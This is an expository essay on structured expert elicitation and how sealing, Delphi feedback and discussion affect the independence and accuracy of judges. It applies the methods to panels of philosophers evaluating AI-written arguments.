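# Structured expert elicitation that keeps judgments independent, and its use on AI-written philosophy

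## What expert elicitation is and three meanings of independence

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for obtaining judgments from experts and combining them. Organisations use it when a decision cannot wait for data. For example, clinicians have used it to estimate how long people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, will live after a cell therapy whose trial had followed patients for only a short time. This case appears in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), written by a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. The task force counts a method as structured only if its organisers prepare a protocol in advance and use it.

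A judge is a panel member whose assessment the organisers collect. The facilitator runs the procedure and passes information between judges, but gives no judgment. Aggregation combines the individual judgments into one result, either by a formula, such as an average, or by discussion until the judges settle on an answer they can share.

The structure guards against predictable mistakes that experts make when they answer casually. They judge an event likely because an example comes easily to mind, they stay too close to the first number they thought of, and they lean towards outcomes in which they have a stake. Casual practice is still common. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to the body that appraises medicines for the British health service. Of these, 23 used expert opinion, but only four appraisals gave specific detail on how the company had obtained it.

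Philosophers now have their own reasons to care about such procedures. In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by AI to start a debate about what scholarship is, as Linacre (2026) reports in *Philosophically speaking*. Other journals have had to deal with large numbers of AI-generated submissions, according to Weinberg (2026) in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes Pensatura, a working prototype that develops philosophical arguments, examines objections and constructs an overall answer. Its makers want it to inform consequential decisions, so somebody will have to decide whether to rely on its output.

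Suppose an AI system writes a short argument that a person who steps into a teleporter, a machine that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, does not survive. This is an AI-written position, meaning a philosophical claim with its supporting argument, produced mainly by an AI system. Ten philosophers read it and all endorse it. There is no answer key to check them against. How much evidence does their agreement provide that the position is correct?

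Expert approval is probably worth something. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, calls it "evidence about evidence" because it tells a reader with little time that the reasoning deserves attention. But he also distinguishes producing a text from nodding along while reading one. His warning is about people who put their own names to AI prose, but a panel judge reads in much the same position, and ten judges can all nod along at the same sentence.

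### Questions without an answer key

The protocols that Soares and colleagues review are used to estimate quantities, such as a survival rate or the share of bacteria that resist an antibiotic. But no later measurement will settle what happens to the teleporter's passenger. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call such questions conceptual and give two conditions. First, the true answer is not realistically accessible, and there is no widely accepted method for finding it. Second, people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments.

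The first condition rules out most of science. Researchers may not know whether a given chemical causes cancer, but they broadly agree on how to find out. Without the second condition, there would be no expertise to draw on, and a panel would only report its members' tastes. Many subjects include both conceptual questions and questions with an agreed method. For example, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms for a voting rule is consistent, but what makes a voting rule fair is a conceptual question.

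Cooper and colleagues also hold that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Suppose someone defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for wellbeing, and a critic replies that the theory breaks down when the amounts of wellbeing are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that this objection is solid, that it is less central than the complaint that the theory conflicts with ordinary moral intuitions, and that it is nearly irrelevant if the defender had only finite cases in mind. Cooper and colleagues concede that their thesis is hard to justify theoretically. They instead point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments.

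This makes "endorse" ambiguous in the teleporter case. The ten philosophers may believe that the passenger dies, or they may only think the argument is good. A judge can rate an argument highly but reject its conclusion, so an organiser who wants to know both has to ask two separate questions.

### Separation, source independence and error independence

The obvious response to the worry that judges agree too readily is to make them independent. Independence can mean three different things, and a panel can be independent in one sense but not in another.

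Separation means that each judge answers without having seen any other judge's answer. An organiser can enforce it by collecting every answer before releasing any. Source independence means that the judges' answers do not come from a common influence, such as the same teacher, text or AI model. Error independence is a statistical condition in which knowing one judge's error does not help predict another's.

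Putting the ten philosophers in ten rooms separates them completely, but it doesn't guarantee source independence. If seven of them learned about personal identity in the same graduate seminar, or if each asks the same chatbot to look for weak points before writing a verdict, many of the answers may still have a single origin.

Now suppose a panel has ten philosophers from different traditions, with no teacher, reading list or software in common. Their sources are independent, apart from the argument under review, which any panel has to share. Suppose also that the argument uses "survive" in one premise to mean that a body continues, and in its conclusion to mean that whatever matters to the traveller continues. The prose is fluent, and most readers miss the shift. The panel then has source independence but not error independence, because an observer who learns that the first judge missed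 the shift should expect the second to have missed it too.

Measurements on human experts suggest that this last failure is common. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used data from panels run by Delft University of Technology, in which experts had answered some questions whose true values were known. They recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the true value on each of these questions, then measured how strongly these results correlated between experts. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight specialists in a study of how accidental releases disperse. All eight were below the true value on eight of 23 questions. Given how often each specialist was low, independent errors would have made all eight low on fewer than one question.

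The evidence of dependence is more mixed across panels. Among five property investment managers the average correlation was 0.32, and the test did not reject independence. It did reject it in 12 of the 26 panels for which Kallen and Cooke give a result, which they thought weaker evidence of dependence than many would have expected. But the test tended to reject independence in panels with many questions with known answers, so some of the other panels may have had too few such questions to reveal a correlation. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, later examined all the studies in the Delft database. Where experts' judgments were correlated, models that accounted for the correlation forecast better than models that ignored it, as most aggregation formulas do.

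Error independence also requires judgments that can be right or wrong. If there is a fact about whether the passenger survives, each judge's verdict is right or wrong, but nobody can look up which. If there is no such fact, error independence still applies to narrower questions, such as whether the argument equivocates. In either case, Kallen and Cooke's method cannot be used on the central question, because it starts from known true values. Agreement among judges cannot replace those values, since ten judges who agree may share an error or may all be right.

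### How many judges is a panel worth?

Correlation has a price, and a short calculation gives it. Suppose the judges score something on a numerical scale, and each score is the correct value plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance s² (the average squared error), and every pair of judges has error correlation r. The variance of the average of n scores is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², which gives

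s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The second term shrinks as the panel grows. The first does not.

With m judges whose errors were independent, the variance would be s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges, meaning how many judges with independent errors would be as informative as the actual panel:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

For ten judges and r = 0.3, a value close to that of the investment managers, this is 10/3.7, or about 2.7. Doubling the panel to twenty raises it only to about 3.0, and a hundred judges raise it to 3.26. The effective number cannot pass 1/r, here 3.33, however large the panel. Five judges with a correlation of 0.1 have an effective number of about 3.6, which is more than any number of judges can reach at 0.3. An organiser would therefore often do better to spend money on finding judges who err differently than on enlarging the panel.

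The result is old. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and found that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) contains the same 1/r ceiling for experts who state probabilities, so at r = 1 a crowd of identical experts is no more accurate than a single one.

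Researchers can measure how correlated AI judges' errors are by giving language models thousands of questions with trusted answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from three different companies were right over 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about a thousand items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

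The effective number is an exact ratio of variances only if all judges have the same error variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes. It describes averages, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also leaves out any bias that the whole panel shares. If all ten philosophers tend to score fluent arguments 15 points too high, their average will also be about 15 points too high, even if their remaining errors are independent.

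The ten philosophers in the teleporter case gave verdicts rather than scores, so the value of their unanimity needs a separate calculation. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of what happens when errors are correlated. If fourteen advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all fourteen are wrong together about once in 20 million cases. If their underlying tendencies to err have a correlation of 0.2 (a different measure from the r above, and usually a larger number), they are all wrong about once in 2,000 cases, and at 0.5 about once in 66. The verdicts alone give no way to tell these cases from the ones where everyone is right.

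Nobody has an estimate of r for philosophers judging AI-written positions, so 2.7 is an illustration, not an estimate of what the ten endorsements are worth. The formula can still show how discussion affects accuracy, since discussion can raise r and lower s² at the same time. Suppose the judges' scores have a variance of 400, a typical error of 20 points on a 100-point scale. With r = 0.3, the average of ten scores has a variance of 148. If a good discussion halves the individual variance to 200 but doubles the correlation to 0.6, the average has a variance of 128. The effective number of judges drops from 2.7 to about 1.6, but the panel's average becomes slightly more accurate. If a discussion raised the correlation without correcting anyone's errors, the average would become less accurate.

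### Four procedures compared

Much of the disagreement over the established procedures is about whether that trade is worth making. Sealed judgments avoid it because each judge records a final assessment before seeing anyone else's. Delphi lets judges revise their answers over several rounds after seeing summaries of the group's answers. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), judges make a private estimate, discuss the question, and then make a second private estimate. Cooke's classical model doesn't include discussion of the answers, and it weights each judge by their performance on seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or soon will.

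All four start with judges answering alone, so each can provide separation at the outset. Source independence depends far more on who sits on the panel, and Soares and colleagues found little guidance on choosing panel members in any of the protocols they reviewed. The table's entries for Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model draw on their comparison.

| Procedure | When judges interact | What they see of others' answers | How the answers become one result |
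|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed judgments | Not before every answer is fixed | Nothing | A formula, such as an equal-weight average or a count of votes |
| Delphi | Never directly; the facilitator passes summaries between rounds | A summary of the previous round, sometimes with reasons | Rounds continue until agreement is close enough, or a formula averages the answers after a fixed number of rounds |
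| IDEA | Between two private rounds, usually in a facilitated discussion | Anonymous first-round answers and the reasons for them | A formula combines the second-round answers, with equal or performance weights |
| Cooke's classical model | No interaction required; a group session may cover the task in general | Nothing before they answer | A formula weights each judge by performance on seed questions |

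## Recording individual judgments before discussion

The easiest way to keep judgments independent is to have each judge record a first judgment before seeing the others', with no changes allowed afterward. This also preserves what each judge thought alone, which tends to get lost in discussion.

### What the judge records and how the organiser fixes it

A verdict alone is a poor record of a judgment. One of the ten philosophers assessing the teleporter argument might rate its strength at 60 on a 100-point scale and add that anything from 45 to 70 would be defensible. She might explain that the second premise assumes, without argument, that a person is identical to a particular body. She would also say what would change her mind, such as a defence of that premise that does not rely on intuitions about copies. The facilitator can then see how firmly she holds the rating, and whether another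 judge who chose 60 did so for the same reason. If she later revises her rating, a reader can check whether anyone had offered such a defence.

The organiser then has to make the record hard to change. An online form that time-stamps and locks each submission is enough if everyone trusts whoever runs the server. If they don't, judges can deposit their answers with a third party that has no stake in the result, or they can use a cryptographic hash, which doesn't require anyone else to hold the text. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches. Each judge publishes the string first and the text later, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text is the original.

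A rating between 0 and 100 has only 101 possible values, so a colleague could hash them all and find the match. Judges therefore add a long random string to their answer before hashing it, and reveal the string along with the answer. A judge could also publish hashes of several different answers and later reveal whichever one suited them, so the organiser should accept exactly one hash per judge. Hashing doesn't prove that a judge worked alone, because the judge could have asked a colleague before hashing the answer.

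Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, offer a useful model for logging later changes. They propose a record for accountants who work with AI, with separate fields for the initial estimate, the answers to some checking questions and the final conclusion, so that a revision doesn't replace the first answer. Their software accepts entries only in the prescribed order and rejects any made after the final conclusion. They caution that the difference between the first and final answers shows how much someone revised, not whether the revision was an improvement.

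No panel member should be able to read a sealed judgment until every judge has answered. Until then, the facilitator only needs to know that it has arrived. Judges should know beforehand whether the organiser will ever publish their answers under their names, since people may write differently for an audience.

Sealing resembles preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, but it fixes the answers rather than limiting how researchers can analyse them. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, preregistered a comparison of reviewers' mean overall scores. They later decided that means were not very meaningful on their scale, switched to a rank-based test and added a second type of score. They disclosed these changes, none of which altered what any reviewer had written. A philosophy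 panel would benefit from both safeguards, because an organiser with ten sealed ratings can still choose between the mean, the median and a count of votes after seeing which gives the most welcome result.

### Sealing a view before reading the AI's output

An organiser can also have the judge seal a judgment earlier, before seeing anything the AI produced. In the accounting proposal, the interface hides the AI's output until the professional has recorded a conclusion, the key evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 percent. Huang and colleagues want to keep a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice, and to encourage them to consider the evidence for themselves. They do not claim that this works, and they call it "an open behavioral question" whether the step reduces harmful reliance on AI or instead anchors people to a wrong first answer. The experiment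 they outline could not settle this, because every participant would record a first estimate.

Research in other fields suggests that people who answer before seeing AI advice are less likely to follow it, whether it is good or bad. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compared radiology sessions in which participants saw the AI's findings at the start with sessions in which they first gave a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether or not it was right, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not make them slower. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises similar work, in which people who decide first rely less on wrong AI recommendations, but experts who decide first also make less use of AI advice when the AI is more accurate. *First Impressions* (2026) reports a related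 pattern for AI summaries of product reviews, which swayed people most when they came first and often prompted no revision when people had already read other users' reviews.

So recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer seems to weaken the AI's influence, both good and bad. Whether that improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when it and the judge disagree. Researchers can measure this in radiology but not on conceptual questions, so it is hard to say whether this step would make a philosophy panel more or less accurate.

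The step does have another use. Unlike an accountant, who can estimate a loan loss without the AI, a philosopher cannot rate an argument before reading it. She can first record and seal her view on the question: how likely the teleporter's passenger is to die, which considerations seem decisive, and what an argument for the opposite answer would have to establish. She then reads the AI-written position and seals a second record, with her rating of the argument, before seeing any other judge's. Suppose the ten judges start with probabilities of death spread between 20% and 80%, and all end up near 90%. The organiser then knows that the text produced their agreement, but not whether its reasoning or its fluent prose persuaded them. If all ten had started near 90%, the organiser could learn very little about the text from their agreement.

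### What happens when judges see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing other people's answers affects estimates on questions with known answers. They put 144 students in isolated cubicles, in sessions of 12, and asked six questions, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average estimate on two questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and no information about the others' estimates on the remaining two. The experimenters paid only for accuracy, so nobody earned more by conforming.

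When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, yet the students became more confident.

An identity in the paper helps to explain this result:

average individual error = collective error + diversity.

Individual error is the squared distance between one person's estimate and the truth, collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 50 and three people guess 20, 40 and 60. Their average is 40, so the collective error is 100, the diversity is 267 and the average individual error is 367. After discussing their guesses, they move to 35, 40 and 45. The average individual error drops to 117, and nobody is further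 from the truth than before. But the average is still 40, so the collective error is still 100, and an outsider who sees three answers between 35 and 45 has no indication that the truth is 50.

*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its participants also made private estimates first, but then discussed each question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten and estimated again in private. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of 16 questions, while people who worked alone did not improve significantly on any.

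They suggest that the students in Zurich may have needed reasons as well as numbers, or a payment for group accuracy. The second explanation looks weak, because discussion helped on just as many questions when the experimenters paid people for their individual accuracy. The choice of measure may also explain part of the conflict. Both of their main tests compared individuals' errors, which can shrink while the group's average stays the same, as in the example above. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model of the process and concludes that whether influence helps depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy. An organiser could see the initial diversity from sealed judgments, but would have no way to see the initial accuracy on a conceptual question.

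In the Zurich experiment, first estimates seemed less diverse when students knew that others would see them, even though no one had yet seen anyone else's. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have expected to feel uneasy about standing out. If so, some conformity can begin before judges record their judgments, which is a reason to promise them anonymity.

Peer review is a closer comparison for expert elicitation than students guessing at crime statistics. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 medical school faculty members to score 47 short research proposals. Once reviewers had recorded their scores, the experimenters showed most of them invented scores from "other reviewers", which were always above or below the reviewer's own. Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of these reviews, nearly always towards the invented scores and usually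 by one point on an eight-point scale. Nobody changed a score in the 30 control reviews, where reviewers saw only their own score again. The organisers based the awards on the first scores. If they had used the revised scores, only two of the six winners would still have won.

Women revised their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited reviewers revised less often than everyone else. Reviewers lowered 64% of very high scores but raised only 24% of very low ones. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, Teplitskiy says that taking other experts' opinions into account is generally good, but that the uneven revision is worrying. A panel that keeps only the revised scores gives extra weight to reviewers who don't change theirs, whether or not they are better judges.

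*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with a second one that had more money at stake, for a total of 369 evaluators and 761 reviews. Compared with evaluators who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. This asymmetry is less certain than it looks, because evaluators with a middling first score, who could have seen either higher or lower ones, cut theirs by 0.63 and raised them by 0.56.

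One evaluator had given a proposal a 5, then lowered it to 3 after seeing invented scores of 1–3, writing that the applicants had not explained how they would control for a confounding factor. The complaint may be fair, but the evaluator might have looked for a different problem after seeing different scores. A philosopher who learns that her colleagues rated an argument poorly can presumably find a weakness in it too.

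The randomised trial at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference, seems to point the other way. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, selected 1,544 papers that looked borderline and on which reviewers had disagreed. For each paper they asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion. Enough reviewers complied that the openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a six-point scale. If reviewers follow whoever speaks first, papers with a positive opener should have done better. But the conference accepted 21% of them, compared with 25% of the papers with a negative opener, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.122). The 95% confidence interval includes an advantage of at most about one percentage point for papers with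 a positive opener.

All the reviewers had filed their reviews before the discussion began, and Stelmakh and colleagues note that attachment to those opinions could have weakened any herding. The result therefore doesn't show that panels can skip recording independent judgments first. The reviewers did take account of each other. They moved towards the average of the initial scores, so the spread shrank, but the average itself barely changed.

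That detail partly reconciles the two sets of results. In the medical school experiments, the invented scores were mostly on one side of the reviewer's own, so moving towards them shifted the average. On a real panel with people on both sides, these moves mostly cancel out. The average changes little, but the organiser can't tell how much the judges first disagreed unless someone kept the original scores.

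Greater agreement after discussion may not mean that judgments have improved. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs. If it had led each pair to the right answer, agreement between pairs should have increased too. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau reviews experiments on peer review and finds clearer evidence of changes in behaviour than of improvements in judgment.

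### Scoring the parts before the whole

Recording judgments before discussion protects judges from other people's first impressions but not from their own. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol in 2019 to address this problem in business decisions, such as whether to acquire a company. The decision-makers first list the few dimensions on which the choice depends. They then score each dimension on its own evidence, without considering what the score implies for the decision. They form an overall view only after scoring every dimension, and may then use their intuition. The idea comes from structured job interviews, where interviewers rate traits one at a time so that a good impression on one does not influence the other ratings.

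For the teleporter argument, the dimensions might be whether each premise is plausible, whether the conclusion follows, whether the key terms keep the same meaning throughout, and whether the argument answers the best objection to it. To score whether the terms keep their meaning, a judge must look at how the argument uses "survive". She would otherwise miss the shift in meaning because the text is fluent.

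Separate scores also make revisions easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues asked reviewers to score a paper overall and in five categories, then showed some of them a corrected version of its main result. Of these reviewers, 41% changed their score for how well the evidence supported the conclusions, 28% changed their overall score, and few changed their scores in the other categories. An organiser with only the overall scores would have seen a smaller effect and would not have known which category it came from.

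The protocol suits arguments less well than acquisitions. A company with weak management may still be worth buying at a low price, but an argument that equivocates on its central term fails however plausible its premises are, so the overall verdict can't be an average of the separate assessments. The judges also share one list of dimensions. If it leaves out the dimension on which the argument fails, even careful judges may all overlook the same flaw, and their errors will be more correlated than if each had made her own list.

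### Does a recorded answer become a position to defend?

The main objection to sealing is that people defend what they have put on record. The radiology result and comments from the medical school experiments, such as "I stand by my initial score," are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues also cite figures from NeurIPS 2016, another machine learning conference, where reviewers changed their scores in fewer than 10% of reviews after authors replied. But reviewers may have kept their scores because the replies were unconvincing, so low rates of revision don't show that they were defending their earlier judgments.

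Liu and colleagues designed a trial to separate the two explanations. They asked 108 computer science researchers to review a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated figure. Half saw the animation stuck on its first frame, which showed an improvement of less than 2%. After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical error and showed them the working figure, where the improvement was over 33%. The experimenter then invited them to revise their scores. The other half saw the working figure from the start. If reviewers anchor on their first scores, the first group's revised scores should have stayed below the second group's scores.

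The first group showed no detectable anchoring to their initial scores. Their evidence score rose from 1.91 to 2.39 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.35 in the group that had seen the correct figure all along. Their overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.04. Neither remaining difference was close to statistically significant. Yet 72% of the reviewers left their overall score unchanged, so infrequent revision doesn't necessarily mean that panel members are unwilling to change their minds.

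The trial addresses only part of the objection. The two groups' initial overall scores differed by just half a point, so partial anchoring would have been hard to detect there. Among reviewers with low confidence, the revised overall scores averaged 5.62 against 6.15, which hints that unsure people may anchor more, but each group had only 13 such reviewers. The correction was also easy to accept, because nobody was to blame for the frozen figure and the new result was beyond dispute. A philosopher who is told that she missed an equivocation has to admit to a misreading to accept the correction, and she can always insist that there was no equivocation.

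The reviewers also revised their judgments in a private call with one experimenter, without colleagues present, so the trial is much stronger evidence for confidential first judgments than for public ones. An organiser can make revising easier still by keeping names off the first answers and telling judges at the start that revision is normal.

Judges may still anchor on the answers they sealed before discussion, but those answers are at least their own. Without a sealed answer, a judge is likely to anchor on the first view she hears, which the rest of the panel hears too. Errors from separate anchors partly cancel in an average when they differ in direction, whereas a shared anchor makes the judges' errors more correlated. This defence of sealed answers fails when the private answers are all wrong in the same way. Averaging cannot correct that mistake, so the panel's best chance is that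 one judge notices it and the others are still willing to change their answers in a second round.

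## Delphi rounds: anonymous answers with feedback

Delphi gives judges that second round without a conversation. Between questionnaires, they read a summary of each other's views. This is called controlled feedback because the facilitator decides what to pass on. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced this step in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked for the Air Force. The method spread slowly at first, but Khodyakov reports in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* that about 20,000 articles use or discuss it, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals.

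### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose the ten philosophers rate the strength of the teleporter argument from 0 to 100, and their first ratings are 20, 25, 60, 65, 65, 70, 70, 75, 80 and 80. The two low raters have noticed that "survive" changes meaning. The facilitator tells everyone the median, 67.5, and the quartiles, 60 and 75, which mark off the middle half of the ratings. Some organisers also ask judges outside the quartiles (here, the two low raters and the two who gave 80) for their reasons and circulate these. Each judge then rates the argument again.

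Fixing the number of rounds in advance is safer than stopping once the answers are close enough, because an organiser who keeps going until the judges agree will nearly always have agreement to report. Extra rounds may not change much either. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes early RAND work in which the spread of answers narrowed mainly between the first and second rounds. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median of the final round, so nobody has to endorse a joint verdict.

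Dalkey (1969) explains in *The Delphi Method* that each of these features addresses a problem with meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals, who sway a group by talking the most, even though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback reduces what he calls noise, which is talk that serves the interests of individuals or the group but doesn't help solve the problem. A statistical answer eases the pressure to conform, because a dissenter's answer still counts if she keeps it to the end.

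But the pressure doesn't disappear. Suppose the two low raters are right, but the facilitator circulates only the median and no reasons. The two see how far they are from the median and move up to 45 and 50. The median stays at 67.5 and the mean rises from 61 to 66, so the panel looks more united although it is further from the truth. Suppose instead that the facilitator circulates their objection, and the four judges who gave 65 or 70 accept it and drop to 35. The median falls to 35 and the middle half of the ratings stretches from 35 to 75, so the panel looks more divided although it is much more accurate.

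Judges in a Delphi panel rate separately only in the first round. They then all see the same summary, which influences their later ratings. A panel that reports only its final round therefore omits the only ratings its judges made separately.

### Dalkey's experiments at RAND

In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues tested the procedure on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The questions were about almanac facts, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to estimate them, and the experimenters could check the results. Dalkey gives 10 experiments and about 13,000 answers in his summary, but 11 experiments and close to 5,000 answers per round in the main text.

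In one experiment comparing Delphi with face-to-face discussion, two groups of five graduate students worked through 20 questions. Whenever one group discussed a question, the other answered it by questionnaire over four rounds. In the discussions, a randomly chosen leader had the group list what it knew, estimate the answer in several ways and try to agree. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Dalkey acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant alone, although a second test, based on ranks, favoured the questionnaires.

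Dalkey gives this result more weight because other results agreed with it. In Robert Campbell's study of short-range economic forecasts, Delphi groups did better on 13 of 16 indices, and groups using whatever method they liked did better on two. In another RAND experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the medians and quartiles, answered again, and only then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. Feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. Discussion then improved it on nine and worsened it on eight. That comparison is a little unfair to discussion, which always came second and had fewer easy errors left to correct. The online discussions in Gürçay and colleagues' experiment improved private estimates, so Dalkey's view that discussion usually makes a group's estimate worse is far from settled.

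His evidence that feedback helps is stronger. After feedback, the group median became more accurate on 89 of the 220 questions, less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. None of the 11 groups got worse on more questions than it improved on. The gains were small, though, and much less marked than the convergence.

To check whether the students had improved simply by thinking twice, Dalkey had one group answer again a day later without feedback. Its median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. Another group answered again after half an hour, and improved on four but got worse on seven. A comparison group that did receive feedback improved on eight and got worse on five. These numbers support Dalkey's conclusion that repetition alone does not help, but they are weaker evidence that feedback does. When the group that had waited a day then received feedback, it improved on six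 questions and got worse on six.

### Why the median moved towards the truth

Judges who move towards the median don't change it unless some of them cross it. Dalkey therefore compared the students who kept their first answers ("holdouts") with those who changed theirs ("swingers"). The holdouts' first answers had been more accurate.

This explains much of the improvement. For a simple example using means, suppose five holdouts average 60 and five swingers average 30, so the group averages 45. The swingers see that figure and move up to an average of 40, which raises the group's average to 50, closer to the holdouts. The group's estimate has improved if the truth is 70 and worsened if the truth is 30, but in neither case has anybody learned anything about the question.

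Delphi's usefulness on a conceptual question therefore depends partly on whether the people who don't change their answers are the better judges. On almanac questions, a student who doesn't change an answer may well know something about the subject. A philosopher who doesn't change a rating may have seen the equivocation, or may have spent 20 years defending the opposite view in print, and the ratings alone don't show which.

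Dalkey also found some movement towards the truth that this account couldn't explain, as if the feedback had brought out knowledge that the students had not used at first. But the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the true answer. He suggested telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, for example that it was lower than 80% of the others. This would give them a reason to think again without giving them a number to move to.

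Dalkey also found that in the first round, errors tended to be smaller on questions where the answers were closer together, so agreement was a useful sign of accuracy. After feedback, the same amount of spread went with a larger error. He thought that "too much convergence has occurred", meaning that the answers had moved together faster than they had improved. If ten philosophers' ratings lie within ten points of each other, their agreement is therefore stronger evidence of accuracy before they have seen a summary of the panel's ratings than after.

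The students also rated their own competence on each question. When the group's average rating was high, its median answer tended to be closer to the truth, and it was closest when the answers also had a narrow spread. However, the students who rated themselves as more competent on a question were not more accurate as a subgroup. An organiser could collect such ratings from philosophers, but without true answers they could not confirm that the group's average rating was still related to its accuracy.

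### Does convergence reflect information or conformity?

Five years after Dalkey's memo, RAND published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), in which one of its own researchers concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman recommended that organisations stop using it until experiments had established its principles.

Rowe and Wright (1999) tallied experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups outperformed ordinary interacting groups in five studies and did worse in one, with two ties. Delphi also did better than "statistical groups", in which a formula combines individual answers and nobody sees anyone else's, in 12 studies and worse in two, again with two ties. This second comparison matters most to an organiser who already has sealed judgments, because it suggests that a round of feedback usually improves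 the group's answer.

The tally counts wins without showing how large they were. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original idea in the expertise of the panel and the kind of feedback. They think a Delphi closer to the original idea might do better, and that researchers should study why individual judges change their minds.

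*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 252 people recruited online. Each participant answered ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and gave a reason and a confidence level. They then saw six to 18 answers from earlier participants, with reasons, and could revise their own. The experimenters always arranged the answers so that two-thirds contradicted the participant's own.

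Even where change was most common, participants changed only just over one answer in ten, fewer than we would expect if people follow majorities. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more, so recruiting flexible judges may not fix a panel.

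The medical school reviewers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment changed 47% of their scores after seeing numbers alone. Part of the difference may come from the scale. A reviewer can move one point out of eight as a courtesy to colleagues, but a yes-or-no forecaster has to reverse her answer to change it at all. Bolger and colleagues suggest something similar, and note that real Delphi surveys, which mostly use graded scales, tend to show much more change than their experiment did. Philosophy panelists who rate arguments from 0 to 100 can very easily make small concessions.

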